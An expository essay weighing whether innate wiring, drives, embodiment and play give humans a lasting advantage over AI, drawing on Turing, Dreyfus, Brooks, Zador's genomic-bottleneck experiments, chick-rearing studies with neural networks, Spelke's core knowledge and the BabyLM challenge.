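# Evolved instincts, embodiment and innate wiring as limits on how far AI can outpace human intelligence

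## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make machines do what people need intelligence to do. For most of the field's history, some philosophers and scientists have held that human intelligence depends on an inheritance that computers lack. Evolution gave people a brain partly wired before birth, drives such as hunger and fear, pain and pleasure, a body that moves and touches things, and a long childhood spent largely in play. A computer program has none of this unless somebody supplies it. It is easy to conclude from this that people will stay ahead of machines for a long time, perhaps for good.

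Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Human intelligence depends on innate structure, drives, a body and play.
2. Machines lack these.
3. Engineers cannot build them in, or can do so only at prohibitive cost.
4. Nothing else does the same work.

Therefore people keep a lasting edge over machines.

Premise 3 combines a stronger claim, that engineers cannot build these things at all, with a weaker one, that building them costs too much. Only the stronger claim would make the barrier permanent, since a barrier based on cost lasts only until prices or methods change.

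The argument depends most on premise 4, which is easy to accept without noticing. Human beings are the only generally intelligent creatures anyone can study, so a feature they happen to have can look like one that any intelligence must have. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026), a preprint by a lawyer in New Delhi, guards against this mistake by counting a property as a requirement only if any general intelligence would need it. It defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. By that definition, a machine could be generally intelligent without learning the way a child does. But the paper still counts one of the disputed items, the grounding of symbols in the world, as a requirement, so the test alone does not refute the argument.

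### The terms

*Innate structure* is the part of a nervous system that the genome and development set before, or independently of, learning from experience. For example, a baby's optic nerves run to the visual parts of its brain before it has seen anything. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thinks such wiring explains most of what animals do. An *instinct* is a behaviour, or a tendency to learn a certain thing, that members of a species have without being taught. A newborn, for instance, sucks on a finger that touches its lips. A *drive* is an inborn motivational state that makes some outcomes worth seeking or avoiding, as hunger makes food worth seeking.

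*Embodiment* means having a body through which a system senses and acts. Someone carrying a full cup of tea, for example, feels it tilt and steadies it before it spills. The body can be simulated, like that of a video-game character that bumps into walls. *Grounding* is the connection between a symbol or internal state and the thing in the world it is about. Someone who has bitten into a lemon connects the word "lemon" to the fruit in a way that someone who has only looked the word up may not. Bakshi asks whether a language model's tokens, the fragments of text it works with, connect to anything beyond other tokens.

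The remaining terms concern learning. A *prior* is an assumption built into a learner before it sees data, which makes some solutions easier to learn than others. Someone who fits a straight line to their heating bills in a spreadsheet is using the prior that the trend is straight. If it is, a few bills are enough to find it, but a straight line can't capture seasonal rises and falls, however many bills there are. Innate structure can act as a prior. A *reward signal* is a number or sensation that indicates to a learner how good an outcome was, such as the taste of the biscuit a dog gets for sitting. *Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error from such a signal, as when a guest in an unfamiliar shower nudges the tap back and forth and remembers which way made the water comfortable.

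*Pretraining* is the first stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of mostly human-made text and other data. The people who wrote that text had bodies and drives, so a pretrained model may get some of the benefits of having them second-hand. For this reason, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares such models to ghosts rather than animals.

### Turing's child machine

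*Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, describes a 1948 report in which Turing considered building a machine with a body and decided against it. Turing imagined replacing a man part by part with cameras, microphones, wheels and a large computer that would control the rest from a distance. He thought this was probably the "sure" way to build a thinking machine, but it would be slow and impractical, and the creature would still have no contact with food, sex or sport. He proposed instead to see what a brain more or less without a body could do in games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. AI research therefore set the body aside early on because that was convenient, although no one had shown that intelligence could do without one.

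Two years later Turing (1950) asked how to program a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation. He estimated that about sixty people working at his own rate would need fifty years to write the program by hand. He suggested instead writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", though he described this as a hope. If a child's brain in fact starts with a good deal built in, the programmer has that much more to write.

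Turing had a reply of sorts to that worry. He compared the search for a good child machine to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment replaces natural selection. He expected the search to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it. He also allowed that a child machine could start with far more built in, even a complete system of logical inference.

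Teaching would rely partly on reward and punishment. A punishment signal makes the machine less likely to repeat whatever came shortly before it, and a reward signal makes it more likely. Turing noted that these definitions do not assume that the machine has feelings. He had taught one simple machine "a few things", but said his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. If the teacher has no other channel, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows to learn it. So Turing also wanted "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could give orders in a symbolic language.

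Turing argued that a machine could be taught without legs or eyes by citing Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in infancy. Her example showed, he wrote, that education can take place as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. This is a good argument against the need for any particular sense but a weak one against the need for a body, since Keller had touch, movement, hunger and a human brain. Turing left the question open, and ended by suggesting that researchers also try giving a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teaching it English by pointing at things.

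### Dreyfus and bodily know-how

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that AI's problem was its lack of a body. His attack on AI began in the 1960s, though people often date it to the 1970s. Papert's scornful reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), dates the first paper to December 1965 and the argument about robots to September 1967. Dreyfus's main target was the research that came after Turing's child machine, rather than the child machine itself. In that research, programmers wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of its leading figures, held that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", as quoted by Dreyfus and Dreyfus (Hubert and his brother Stuart).

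Dreyfus argued against this view in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He held that people recognise things by starting from a loose expectation of the whole, which determines what the parts are, rather than by checking off traits. Someone who reaches for water and drinks milk by mistake tastes neither for a moment. They can make out details, such as whether the milk is fresh or sour, only once they have the right expectation.

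Following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus located these expectations in the body. A learner driver follows rules slowly and awkwardly until, at some point, the body takes over and the driving becomes smoother than the rules ever made it. The skill then transfers, so that a person can recognise a rough surface by hand, foot or eye. If a hand waving at random touches something that satisfies a need, the skilled person can do that again without using geometry.

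People also use this kind of know-how to tell what is relevant. Dreyfus borrowed an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which someone betting on a race reads that a jockey's mother died yesterday and sees at once that it matters. A program would have to store that fact among countless others about the jockey and then check whether each one affects the race, a calculation that Dreyfus thought it could never finish.

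The psychologist N. S. Sutherland called the drives of hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain "parochial", because one can imagine an intelligent system without them. Dreyfus answered that bodily needs, directly or indirectly, give people their sense of the task at hand, and with it their sense of what is significant. He did not think a programmer could replace these needs with a table of goals, because a person who feels a need is at first only restless, and finds out what the need was for by satisfying it.

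Dreyfus's argument was about digital computers running explicit rules. He granted, in a parenthesis, that he saw no reason in principle why people could not build an artificial embodied agent from components sufficiently like those of a human being. According to the abstract of *Mind Over Machine*, he thought humanlike intelligence would require a body and a society more or less like ours, but that AI was not fundamentally impossible.

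Phones now routinely transcribe the speech of strangers, although Dreyfus thought further progress towards a dictating machine unlikely. He had used speech recognition as a striking example of perception that starts from the whole. He may still be right about how people listen, but machines can transcribe speech without a human body.

### Brooks and building from the bottom up

Dreyfus had noted the irony that computers did best at logic, supposedly the highest human faculty, and worst at abilities that people share with animals. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Brooks, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew a practical lesson from much the same contrast. His *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) proposed the "physical grounding hypothesis" that an intelligent system needs representations connected to the physical world through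 sensors and motors. He wrote that the world "is its own best model". It is always up to date, and a robot that senses it in the right way and often enough has little use for an internal copy.

Brooks's robots show what he meant. In one called Allen, the lowest layer of control steered the robot away from obstacles. A layer above that picked a random direction about every ten seconds, and another looked for distant places and steered towards them. The obstacle-avoiding layer kept running throughout. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) reports that such robots worked unsupervised in ordinary offices.

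Brooks justified starting so low by appealing to evolution's timetable. By his figures, single cells arose roughly 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates 550 million years ago and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, but writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that language and reason are rather simple once a creature can move about, sense its surroundings and stay alive. He noted the opposite reading, that symbols were the key invention and AI can therefore begin with them, and replied that mobile robots relying on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones.

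That comparison concerns mobile robots, where good sensing should help most, so it is weak evidence about tasks like proving theorems. The time evolution took to produce reason is also a poor guide to how hard it would be for engineers to build deliberately, because evolution was not directed at that goal. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argued that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and that programs could act in real software environments such as operating systems and databases. Such programs would still be agents that sense and act, but they would not need physical bodies.

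Brooks's early work supports only part of the argument for a human edge. He held that intelligence needs a physical grounding, and he set out to give machines one. The argument for a lasting human advantage also needs the premise that engineers cannot do this, or cannot afford to, and these papers do not support that premise.

### Three strengths of the conclusion

A "lasting edge" for humans can mean that machines will never match people overall, that machines will match people later than expected, or that they will trail people only in certain abilities, and different evidence is relevant to each meaning.

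The conclusion "never" requires the strictest reading of the premises, which is that nobody can ever build the inheritance into a machine and nothing can ever replace it. One machine that could learn the whole range of human work as well as people do would refute that conclusion. Short of that, it becomes less plausible each time a machine gains an ability that supposedly required a body or a drive, whether the machine does without them or uses engineered copies. Past failures cannot establish it, as Dreyfus conceded in a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, where he asked optimists to show that the human context can be either ignored or programmed. Turing's child machine suggests another option, in which the machine learns the context. Bakshi makes a weaker claim than "never", that neither a single advance in design nor further scaling (larger models, more data and more computation)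 can by itself produce general intelligence, and he gives five predictions with the results that would count against them.

The claim that machines will catch up later than expected is too vague to assess unless it specifies who expected it and by when. Dreyfus quotes Simon as predicting that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do, and that deadline passed long ago. But the delay supports the argument only if the lack of bodies or drives caused it. Brooks writes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that new research ideas generally take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, and some take much longer, so much of the delay needs no special explanation. Abilities that arrived on schedule or early in machines without the supposedly necessary body or drives would count against this version of the argument. Dictation is mixed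 evidence, because it arrived far later than early enthusiasts had promised, but in machines without bodies.

The most modest version of the argument is that machines will trail people in particular abilities, which can be tested once someone specifies the ability and the conditions of comparison. Brooks (2025) makes such a claim in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, predicting that today's humanoid robots will not learn to be dexterous despite the hundreds of millions or perhaps billions of dollars that investors and technology companies are spending to train them. A present-day humanoid that learned to handle unfamiliar objects about as deftly as a person would prove him wrong. Success by a quite different robot would not refute his forecast, but it would count against the broader view that people will always be more dexterous than machines.

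## How a genome can specify a working brain

In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argued that animal brains start out far from blank, whereas Turing had hoped that a child's brain would be nearly blank. On Zador's account, most of what animals do comes from their genomes, and the young learn quickly because they are born with the right wiring. If he is right, this strongly supports the claim that intelligence depends on innate structure. Later experiments by Zador and his colleagues suggest that engineers can build such structure into a machine in simple cases.

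### Animals that start out competent

Zador began with how little time young animals have to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, a squirrel jumps from tree to tree within months, and a spider is born ready to hunt. Many animals function well after a million seconds, or less than twelve days, and some need far less. Zador doubted that any learning algorithm, even one better than those already discovered, could learn so much from so little experience. He thought most of the behaviour was more likely to be innate.

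His most striking example is burrowing in deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows whose tunnels differ greatly in length and complexity. Pups raised by foster mothers of another species grow up to dig like their biological parents, so they can't have copied the design from their foster mothers. They might still arrive at it through practice, but then they must have inherited whatever leads each species to its own design.

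Other examples are weaker. A squirrel that jumps well at a few months old has had time to practise. Zador did not count behaviours, so "most" is a judgment, and it is most likely to hold for insects and other short-lived animals. He called people an outlier because they perhaps spend longer learning than any other animal. Even in people, he saw an inborn frame that learning fills in. For example, infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, but they have to learn whose faces they are.

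A more direct test is to prevent a brain from learning while it forms. Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024), in *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, did this with zebrafish. A six-day-old larva turns and swims to follow a moving pattern, a reflex that lets it hold its place in a stream. From 36 hours after fertilisation until the sixth day, the researchers kept the fish in an anaesthetic that blocks nerve impulses. Then they washed the drug out, let the fish recover in the dark, and tested them. In the first hour, 55% of the fish's turns were in the right direction, rising to 75% after two hours, 89% after six and 93% after a day, compared with 96% for fish raised normally.

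Brain recordings suggest that the rise over that first day was not due to rapid learning. Cells that respond to one direction of movement had their mature preferences as soon as they became active. The treatment did harm the fish. They swam less than half as often as normal ones, and many had hunched backs. The drug also left other kinds of signalling between cells intact, so "without activity" here means only without nerve impulses.

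This reflex is a poor guide to how whole brains develop. According to *Spontaneous and evoked activity patterns diverge over development*, disturbing the spontaneous firing that precedes experience made circuits develop abnormally in several other systems. Even in zebrafish, experience matters for harder tasks. *Functional Integration of Newborn Neurons in the Zebrafish Optic Tectum* cites evidence that larvae kept temporarily in the dark were worse at hunting long afterwards.

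### When inborn skill beats learning

Zador used a comparison to explain why evolution would favour inborn skill. Suppose species X performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while species Y starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to reach the same adult level. X will outcompete Y, because more of its young survive the first month and its generations are shorter. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, with Zador as a senior author, simulated a similar competition within a population in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). Within several dozen generations, animals with high inborn skill displaced those that had to learn everything.

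A species that relies on learning can outcompete one that relies on inborn skill if learning makes its adults more capable than inborn skill alone could. This is likely when the environment changes within a lifetime or differs from place to place. For instance, a fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

By this reasoning, a childhood as long and helpless as the human one should evolve only if learning brings later benefits that outweigh the disadvantages. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledged that their simple model does not explain why young mammals stay helpless for so long. Human childhood is therefore hard to explain with a theory that puts instinct first, although a long period of learning may depend on inborn structure that makes the right things easy to learn.

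### Why the genome cannot list the connections

If a skill is inborn, the information for it has to reach the next generation, mainly through DNA. Shuvaev and colleagues compared the space available in the genome with the space needed to list every neural connection. They contrast humans with *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with 302 neurons.

| | Worm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | about 10^10 (cortex only) |
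| Capacity of the genome, in bits | about 2 × 10^8 | about 10^9 |
| Bits needed to list the connections | about 9 × 10^4 | at least 10^15 |

The worm's genome has about 100 million base pairs, each of which can be one of four kinds and so holds two bits. A table showing whether each of the worm's 302 neurons connects to each other neuron has 302 × 302 entries, or about 91,000. The genome could hold more than two thousand copies of that table. The human genome is too small for the equivalent table by a factor of between a hundred thousand and a million.

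Zador had calculated this differently in 2019, for the whole brain. With 10^11 neurons, naming the target of one connection takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits. At a thousand connections per neuron there are 10^14 connections, and naming all their targets takes 3.7 × 10^15 bits. He put the genome at three billion letters, which at two bits each comes to 750 megabytes, and he rounded this up to a limit of about one gigabyte. Shuvaev and colleagues' figure of 10^9 bits is several times smaller, but both are so far below 3.7 × 10^15 bits that the difference hardly matters. The genome also has to specify the rest of the body, so the brain's share must be smaller still.

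Zador called this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck". A human genome cannot list every connection in the brain, so it must contain rules for making them. A short rule can wire a very large network, as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" lays out a grid of any size. Real nerve fibres find their targets partly by chemical markers on the surfaces of other cells. Much of the cortex may consist of copies of one basic circuit.

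However, a genome too short to list the brain's connections is also what we would expect if experience supplied most of the detail, so its length does not favour instinct over learning. A rule that produces a grid, or many copies of one circuit, is also very different from a rule that produces a spider's ability to build a web. The case for inborn skill therefore needed a demonstration that a short description can encode a particular ability.

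### A small network that wires a large one

Shuvaev and colleagues set out to show this with artificial neural networks. These networks consist of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, and their abilities depend on the strengths, or weights, of the connections between units. Normally the weights start out random and training adjusts them. The researchers wanted a network that could do its job before any training, with weights that came from a description much shorter than the weights themselves.

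Their first task was to recognise handwritten digits. The large network, which plays the part of the brain, had 784 input units (one for each pixel), 800 units in the middle and ten outputs, with 636,010 adjustable numbers in all. Much smaller "genomic" networks played the part of the genome. Every unit in the large network had a label of ten binary digits, which stand in for the molecular markers on a real neuron. A genomic network took the labels of two units and gave out the strength of the connection between them. The procedure ran as follows:

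1. Give the large network random weights and train it briefly on the task, using 10,000 images.
2. Train the genomic networks to reproduce the resulting weights from the labels alone.
3. Use the genomic networks to generate a complete new set of weights, and install it in the large network.
4. Train the large network briefly again from this new starting point, and repeat the cycle 500 times.

The genomic networks are too small to memorise the weights, so they can reproduce only regular patterns in them. Each cycle therefore pushes the large network towards solutions with a short description. Formally, the aim is to minimise

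J = E₀(G) + λH(G)

where G is the artificial genome, E₀(G) is the error of the large network before it has had any training of its own, H(G) is the complexity of the genome, and λ sets how much complexity counts against accuracy. In practice the researchers fixed the size of the genome and reduced the error as far as they could.

A network with random weights gets 10% of digits right, and ordinary training brings it to about 98%. With weights generated from 1,973 numbers, a 322-fold compression, the large network scored 94% on new images before any further training. With only 613 numbers, a 1,038-fold compression, it scored 79%. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights among the connections, the score fell to chance, so accuracy depended on which connections had which weights, not just on the weights being about the right size.

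They then gave the network small pictures of clothing to sort, in the same format as the digits. It learned slightly more slowly with the inherited weights than with random ones, as though it first had to unlearn the digits. The artificial genome held one narrow instinct that slowed learning when the task changed, whereas Zador had suggested that squeezing a brain through a small genome would favour general-purpose wiring. The researchers' explanation was that both sets of pictures were too simple to require anything general.

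### Photographs, video games and a running cheetah

Results on the next task support that explanation. The researchers used a nine-layer network with about 1.4 million weights to classify colour photographs into ten categories, such as airplanes and cats. With weights generated from a description compressed 92-fold, the network scored 76% before training, compared with 89% for a fully trained network. When the task changed to photographs of house numbers, a network that started from the generated weights learned as fast as one that started from a full copy of the trained weights.

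The compressed version did better than the copy for the early layers. When only the first layer came from the genomic network, the large network reached 50% accuracy on house numbers after about 3.2 passes through the training images, compared with 4.8 when that layer was copied directly. Inheriting only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. A plausible explanation is that early layers respond to features common to most images, which compression preserves well, while the last layers are specific to the original categories.

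Compression also worked for reinforcement learning. In the video game BeamRider, a network of 3.3 million weights, compressed roughly 3,500-fold, played almost as well before training as a trained network. The researchers then tested a simulated cheetah rewarded for moving forward quickly. Ordinary training often produced odd movements, such as tumbling on its head or gliding upside down, that scored about as well as running. Networks that started from compressed weights ran normally from the first attempt. When the researchers raised gravity by half, both kinds of network did badly at first, but the compressed ones adapted much sooner because they had no odd movements to unlearn. The cheetah network had only about 6,000 weights and was compressed only 4.9-fold, so this test is weaker evidence than the image results that a very short description can specify a working network.

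On the original photographs, compressed networks started at a higher level but then improved no faster than a random network that had reached the same level, so they had inherited a skill but not a better ability to learn. Zador made the stronger claim in 2019 that animals learn so fast because of their inborn wiring. The transfer results support this only for related tasks.

The method also differs from evolution in that what the large network learns in one cycle goes directly into the artificial genome for the next, as though parents could write their education into their DNA. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledged that this is biologically unrealistic. The experiments show that short descriptions of skilled networks exist and that engineers with good training methods can find them, but they provide little evidence about how hard it is to find them by random mutation and selection.

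Some work does use evolutionary search. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes a study in which Stöckl, Lang and Maass used it to adjust the probabilities that one type of cell connects to another. The resulting networks could carry out basic computations and control movement without learning first.

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) applied the genomic method to short-term memory in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*. Their network reads a stream of ones and zeros and outputs whether the most recent digits contain an odd or even number of ones. To handle longer stretches, it adds copies of a module of 20 to 80 neurons, and a small network generates the connections from each module to the next. At the larger module sizes, training those connections directly added thousands of weights with every new module,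 while generating them kept the number of trained weights nearly constant. Among smaller modules, the generated connections also withstood random disturbance better. But this is a toy task, and training was sensitive to its random starting point, so some runs made no progress for a while.

### What the gigabyte leaves out

These findings offer some encouragement to people who expect a lasting human edge. A newborn's brain carries the results of selection over hundreds of millions of years, while an artificial network usually starts from random numbers. Zador suggested that "supervised evolution" might be as accurate a name for training artificial networks as "supervised learning", because training has to supply both what animals inherit through evolution and what they learn in their lifetimes. He also thought that a machine that can do what people do would need the same design principles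 as a brain. He wrote that a plane flies faster and higher than a bird but cannot dive into the water to catch a fish, and that human intelligence is a similarly specialised set of skills.

That is an analogy, and part of the evidence he gave with it is now out of date. In 2019 he wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in several abilities, including language. Language models have since surpassed four-year-olds at language, and nobody copied their wiring from a brain.

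The genome's small capacity is also evidence against a permanent human edge over AI. The DNA instructions for building a human brain, along with the rest of the body, fit into less than a gigabyte, which Zador compared to about an hour of streaming video. If inborn structure is that compact, engineers might find something equivalent by searching, or copy parts of it from biology. But a short description can still be very hard to find, just as a short password can be very hard to guess, and evolution had an enormous number of tries.

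Copying is difficult for a different reason, because DNA builds nothing by itself. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, compare the genome to the compressed code inside an image-generating network, which becomes a picture only when another part of the network, the decoder, expands it. In an embryo, the cells are the decoder. A fertilised egg inherits particular proteins that begin to read the DNA. As cells divide, new types of cell appear that read different parts of it, so development keeps producing new decoders. Much of the embryo's shape comes from physical processes, such as protein folding and membrane stretching, that the genome does not have to encode.

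The gigabyte therefore measures only the inherited file, not everything needed to use it. How much this helps the case for a human edge depends on what the decoder adds. Mitchell and Cheney note that the previous generation's genome directed the making of the egg's proteins, so the egg is probably not a large separate store of evolved knowledge. The laws of physics apply equally to brains and other organs. It seems likely that the egg is essential for reading the human genome but adds rather little that is specific to intelligence. According to *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025), random events and the environment during development also produce differences between brains that nobody could predict from the genome alone. Most of these brains still work, so a machine would not need to reproduce the exact differences.

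Using the human genome directly would require simulating a growing embryo in great detail, but an engineer who only wants compact inborn structure can choose a simpler decoder. In the digit experiment, the decoder was a small network run once for each pair of units. The researchers made decoding easier by supplying the labels, which for the input units gave each pixel's position in the image. An embryo has to establish such positions by growing.

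Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026), in *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, restored some of that growth by simulating a fish-like visual system that gains neurons and changes shape as it ages. They used artificial evolution to find one small network that could wire this system at every age. The simulated fish had to swim towards a light or follow moving stripes, much like the real larvae that Barabási and colleagues tested. Wiring rules evolved only on the youngest or the oldest brain generally failed at other ages. Rules evolved on three ages usually worked at the ages in between, though less consistently on the light task. But the researchers specified when each neuron appeared, where it sat and how quickly it responded, so only the wiring evolved.

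*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports an 8.4-fold advantage in competence for networks grown from a compact artificial genome over randomly wired ones. The paper acknowledges weaknesses in this comparison. Only 65 of the random networks were competent, and their connection strengths were distributed differently from those of the grown networks. The researchers also did not test other compact ways of describing a network, so an equally short wiring rule might work just as well as growth.

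## Whether inborn structure explains learning from little data

*Sample efficiency* is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. People look far more sample-efficient than language models, and Zador's account of animals suggests a reason. If inborn wiring lets a colt walk within hours, perhaps it also lets a child learn to talk within a few years. If so, engineers would have to find an equivalent of that wiring before machines could learn from as little experience.

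### Counting what a child takes in

Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, according to an estimate cited in *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023). At that rate, a 13-year-old has heard between 26 and 91 million words. Most leading developers no longer publish how much text they use, so comparisons often rely on Chinchilla, a model from 2022. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion words, according to BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on about as much language as a child hears. That is well over 10,000 words for every word the 13-year-old has heard. Models are still usually trained on trillions of words, according to Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*.

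The ratio is less informative than it looks, because some of the extra text goes toward extra knowledge. A large language model learns law, chemistry, programming and dozens of languages from its trillions of words, and no 13-year-old learns all of that.

Children also get much more than words. They see and touch things, and find out what happens when they push a cup off a table. In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) suggested a rough way to count the images children see. If a brain learns from a new image every tenth of a second, as one theory has it, an hour of looking supplies 36,000 images. At twelve waking hours a day, a child would pass 600 million before turning four. Most of these images are nearly identical to the one before, so the total greatly overstates their variety. Sight also can't fully explain how children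 learn language from so few words, since children born blind learn to talk too.

Evolution's contribution is even harder to measure. Selection acted on countless ancestors, but the genomic bottleneck limits how much of the result a baby can inherit. The genome doesn't contain English vocabulary, and a baby adopted into another country learns whatever language people speak there. Babies must therefore inherit something more general, such as a readiness to attend to voices or to take a new word as the name of a whole object.

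Whether to count evolution's experience in the child's total is partly a matter of convention. Giving an animal and a machine the same experience and comparing what they learn is more useful.

### Chicks raised with a single object

Researchers can control everything a chick sees, which they can't do with a child. In a 2013 experiment, Justin Wood hatched chicks in darkness and put each one in a chamber with screens on two walls. For the first week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual one on the screens, turning back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. Chicks become attached to, or imprint on, the first conspicuous thing they see. In the second week, one screen showed the chick's own object, usually from a new angle, and the other showed an unfamiliar object. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time with its own object.

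The chicks were right on 79% of trials when the angle was familiar and 69% when it was new, compared with 50% by chance. New angles are hard because turning one of these objects can change its image more than replacing it with the other object does.

For the 2021 comparison with machines, Lee, Gujarathi and Wood built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine and had a simulated agent wander around it at random with a camera on its head. After discarding pictures with no object in them, they had 10,000 small pictures for each of the four conditions in which Wood had raised his chicks (two objects, each seen from two ranges of angles). They used these to train convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors to every part of a picture. This design builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

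The networks learned without labels. In the two most successful methods, a network learned to produce similar internal descriptions of altered copies of the same picture, such as a cropped copy and a recoloured one. A network can't respond by walking to a screen, so the researchers froze it and trained a simple classifier to tell the two objects apart from its descriptions. They trained this classifier on labelled pictures from some angles and tested it on pictures from the other angles.

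All the label-free methods did as well as the chicks or better when the classifier had seen ten of the twelve angles. The methods based on altered copies still did about as well as the chicks when it had seen only one or two. A network trained on millions of labelled photographs beat the chicks by only 4.9 percentage points when the classifier had seen one angle.

Lee and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks needed no more data than newborn animals. But a defender of inborn structure could reply that these networks also have built-in structure, because their design was inspired by animal visual systems. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, therefore repeated the comparison with vision transformers, which lack the spatial assumptions built into convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square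 patches and has to learn how the patches relate and where each one is. Researchers generally think such networks need very large amounts of data.

The main transformer learned from time. It received 80,000 pictures from the virtual chamber, taken at ten per second, and adjusted itself to reduce

loss(t) = −log { [exp(s(t, t+1)/τ) + exp(s(t, t+2)/τ)] / Σₖ exp(s(t, k)/τ) }

Here s(t, k) is the similarity between the network's representations of pictures t and k, and the sum runs over all the other pictures in the batch. The constant τ, set at 0.5, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss falls as a picture's representation becomes more similar to those of the next two pictures, relative to the others. Successive pictures usually show the same object from slightly different positions, so the network learns to represent different views of an object similarly.

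These transformers matched or beat the chicks when the classifier was trained on eleven angles, and matched them when it was trained on one. Untrained transformers did worst, and scores rose steadily as the number of pictures increased from 1,250 to 80,000. A second kind of transformer, which learned by filling in hidden parts of video, also matched the chicks. Convolutional networks trained with the time-based method did better than both kinds of transformer, by 7.3% and 19.6% respectively. Pandey and colleagues thought the convolutional networks' built-in spatial structure might explain this, but had not tested the idea. Such structure may therefore help, but the transformers matched the chicks without it.

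This is good evidence that a learner with a very narrow upbringing can recognise an object from new angles without inborn knowledge of objects or space. It does not show that chicks lack such knowledge, since a brain may have wiring that another learner could do without. The transformers also started with a very small prior, because the researchers had built in the assumption that whatever is in view now was probably in view a moment ago.

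The classifier is a bigger problem for the comparison. It learned from labelled pictures of both objects, whereas a chick had no labels and had never seen the second object before the tests began. Pandey and colleagues also tried a version with no labels at any stage. It scored above chance, a weaker result than matching the chicks.

The transformer also learned from a smaller set of images than a chick would see, with more repetition. Its 80,000 images amount to a little over two hours of viewing, but it went through them 100 times, for 8 million presentations in all. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn animal takes in about 430,000 images in its first day, allowing for sleep, which would give a chick roughly 3 million in its week with the object. A chick also chooses where to go and what to look at, while the transformer had no control over its images.

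### What infants expect of objects

In *What Babies Know* (2022), the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants have several inborn systems of "core knowledge" in addition to a general ability to learn. Each system covers one subject, such as objects, places, number or other agents. The system for objects treats a thing as a connected body that moves as a unit, follows an unbroken path and affects other things only by touching them. A baby with such a system would not have to learn from scratch that a toy hidden behind a cushion still exists.

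Babies can't say what they expect, so experimenters measure how long they look, assuming that babies look longer at something new or surprising. In 1983, Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers took the block away and showed them either one long rod or two short ones with a gap between them. The infants looked longer at the two short rods, as though they had taken the moving ends for a single object.

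But an ability present at four months is not necessarily inborn. By then a baby has had plenty of time to learn, and has seen some 50 million images at the rate that Pandey and colleagues assume. When Alan Slater and colleagues tested newborns in 1990, the babies looked longer at the complete rod, as though they had seen two pieces. Eloisa Valenza and colleagues reported in 2006 that newborns saw a single object when the display used a kind of motion better suited to their eyesight. On this evidence, babies may be born able to see the two ends as one object, but only under favourable conditions.

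The chick studies don't settle the matter, because they tested only whether a learner can recognise an object from a new angle. Spelke's claim also covers expectations about how hidden objects behave and about numbers and other people. A general learner might acquire those expectations from experience too, but success at recognising objects doesn't show that it would.

### Language models with a child's ration of words

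BabyLM allows the same sort of test for language, although it can match only the number of words in a child's experience. Its main track allows 100 million words, slightly more than the upper estimate for a 13-year-old, and a smaller track allows 10 million. Under the 2026 rules, a model may go through its text at most ten times.

The standard grammar test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The boxes by the door are heavy" and "The boxes by the door is heavy". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some small models did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The small models did worse than Llama and people on a broader set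 of language-understanding tasks. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best grammar scores on the 2026 leaderboard in early May were 80.75% for English, 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese.

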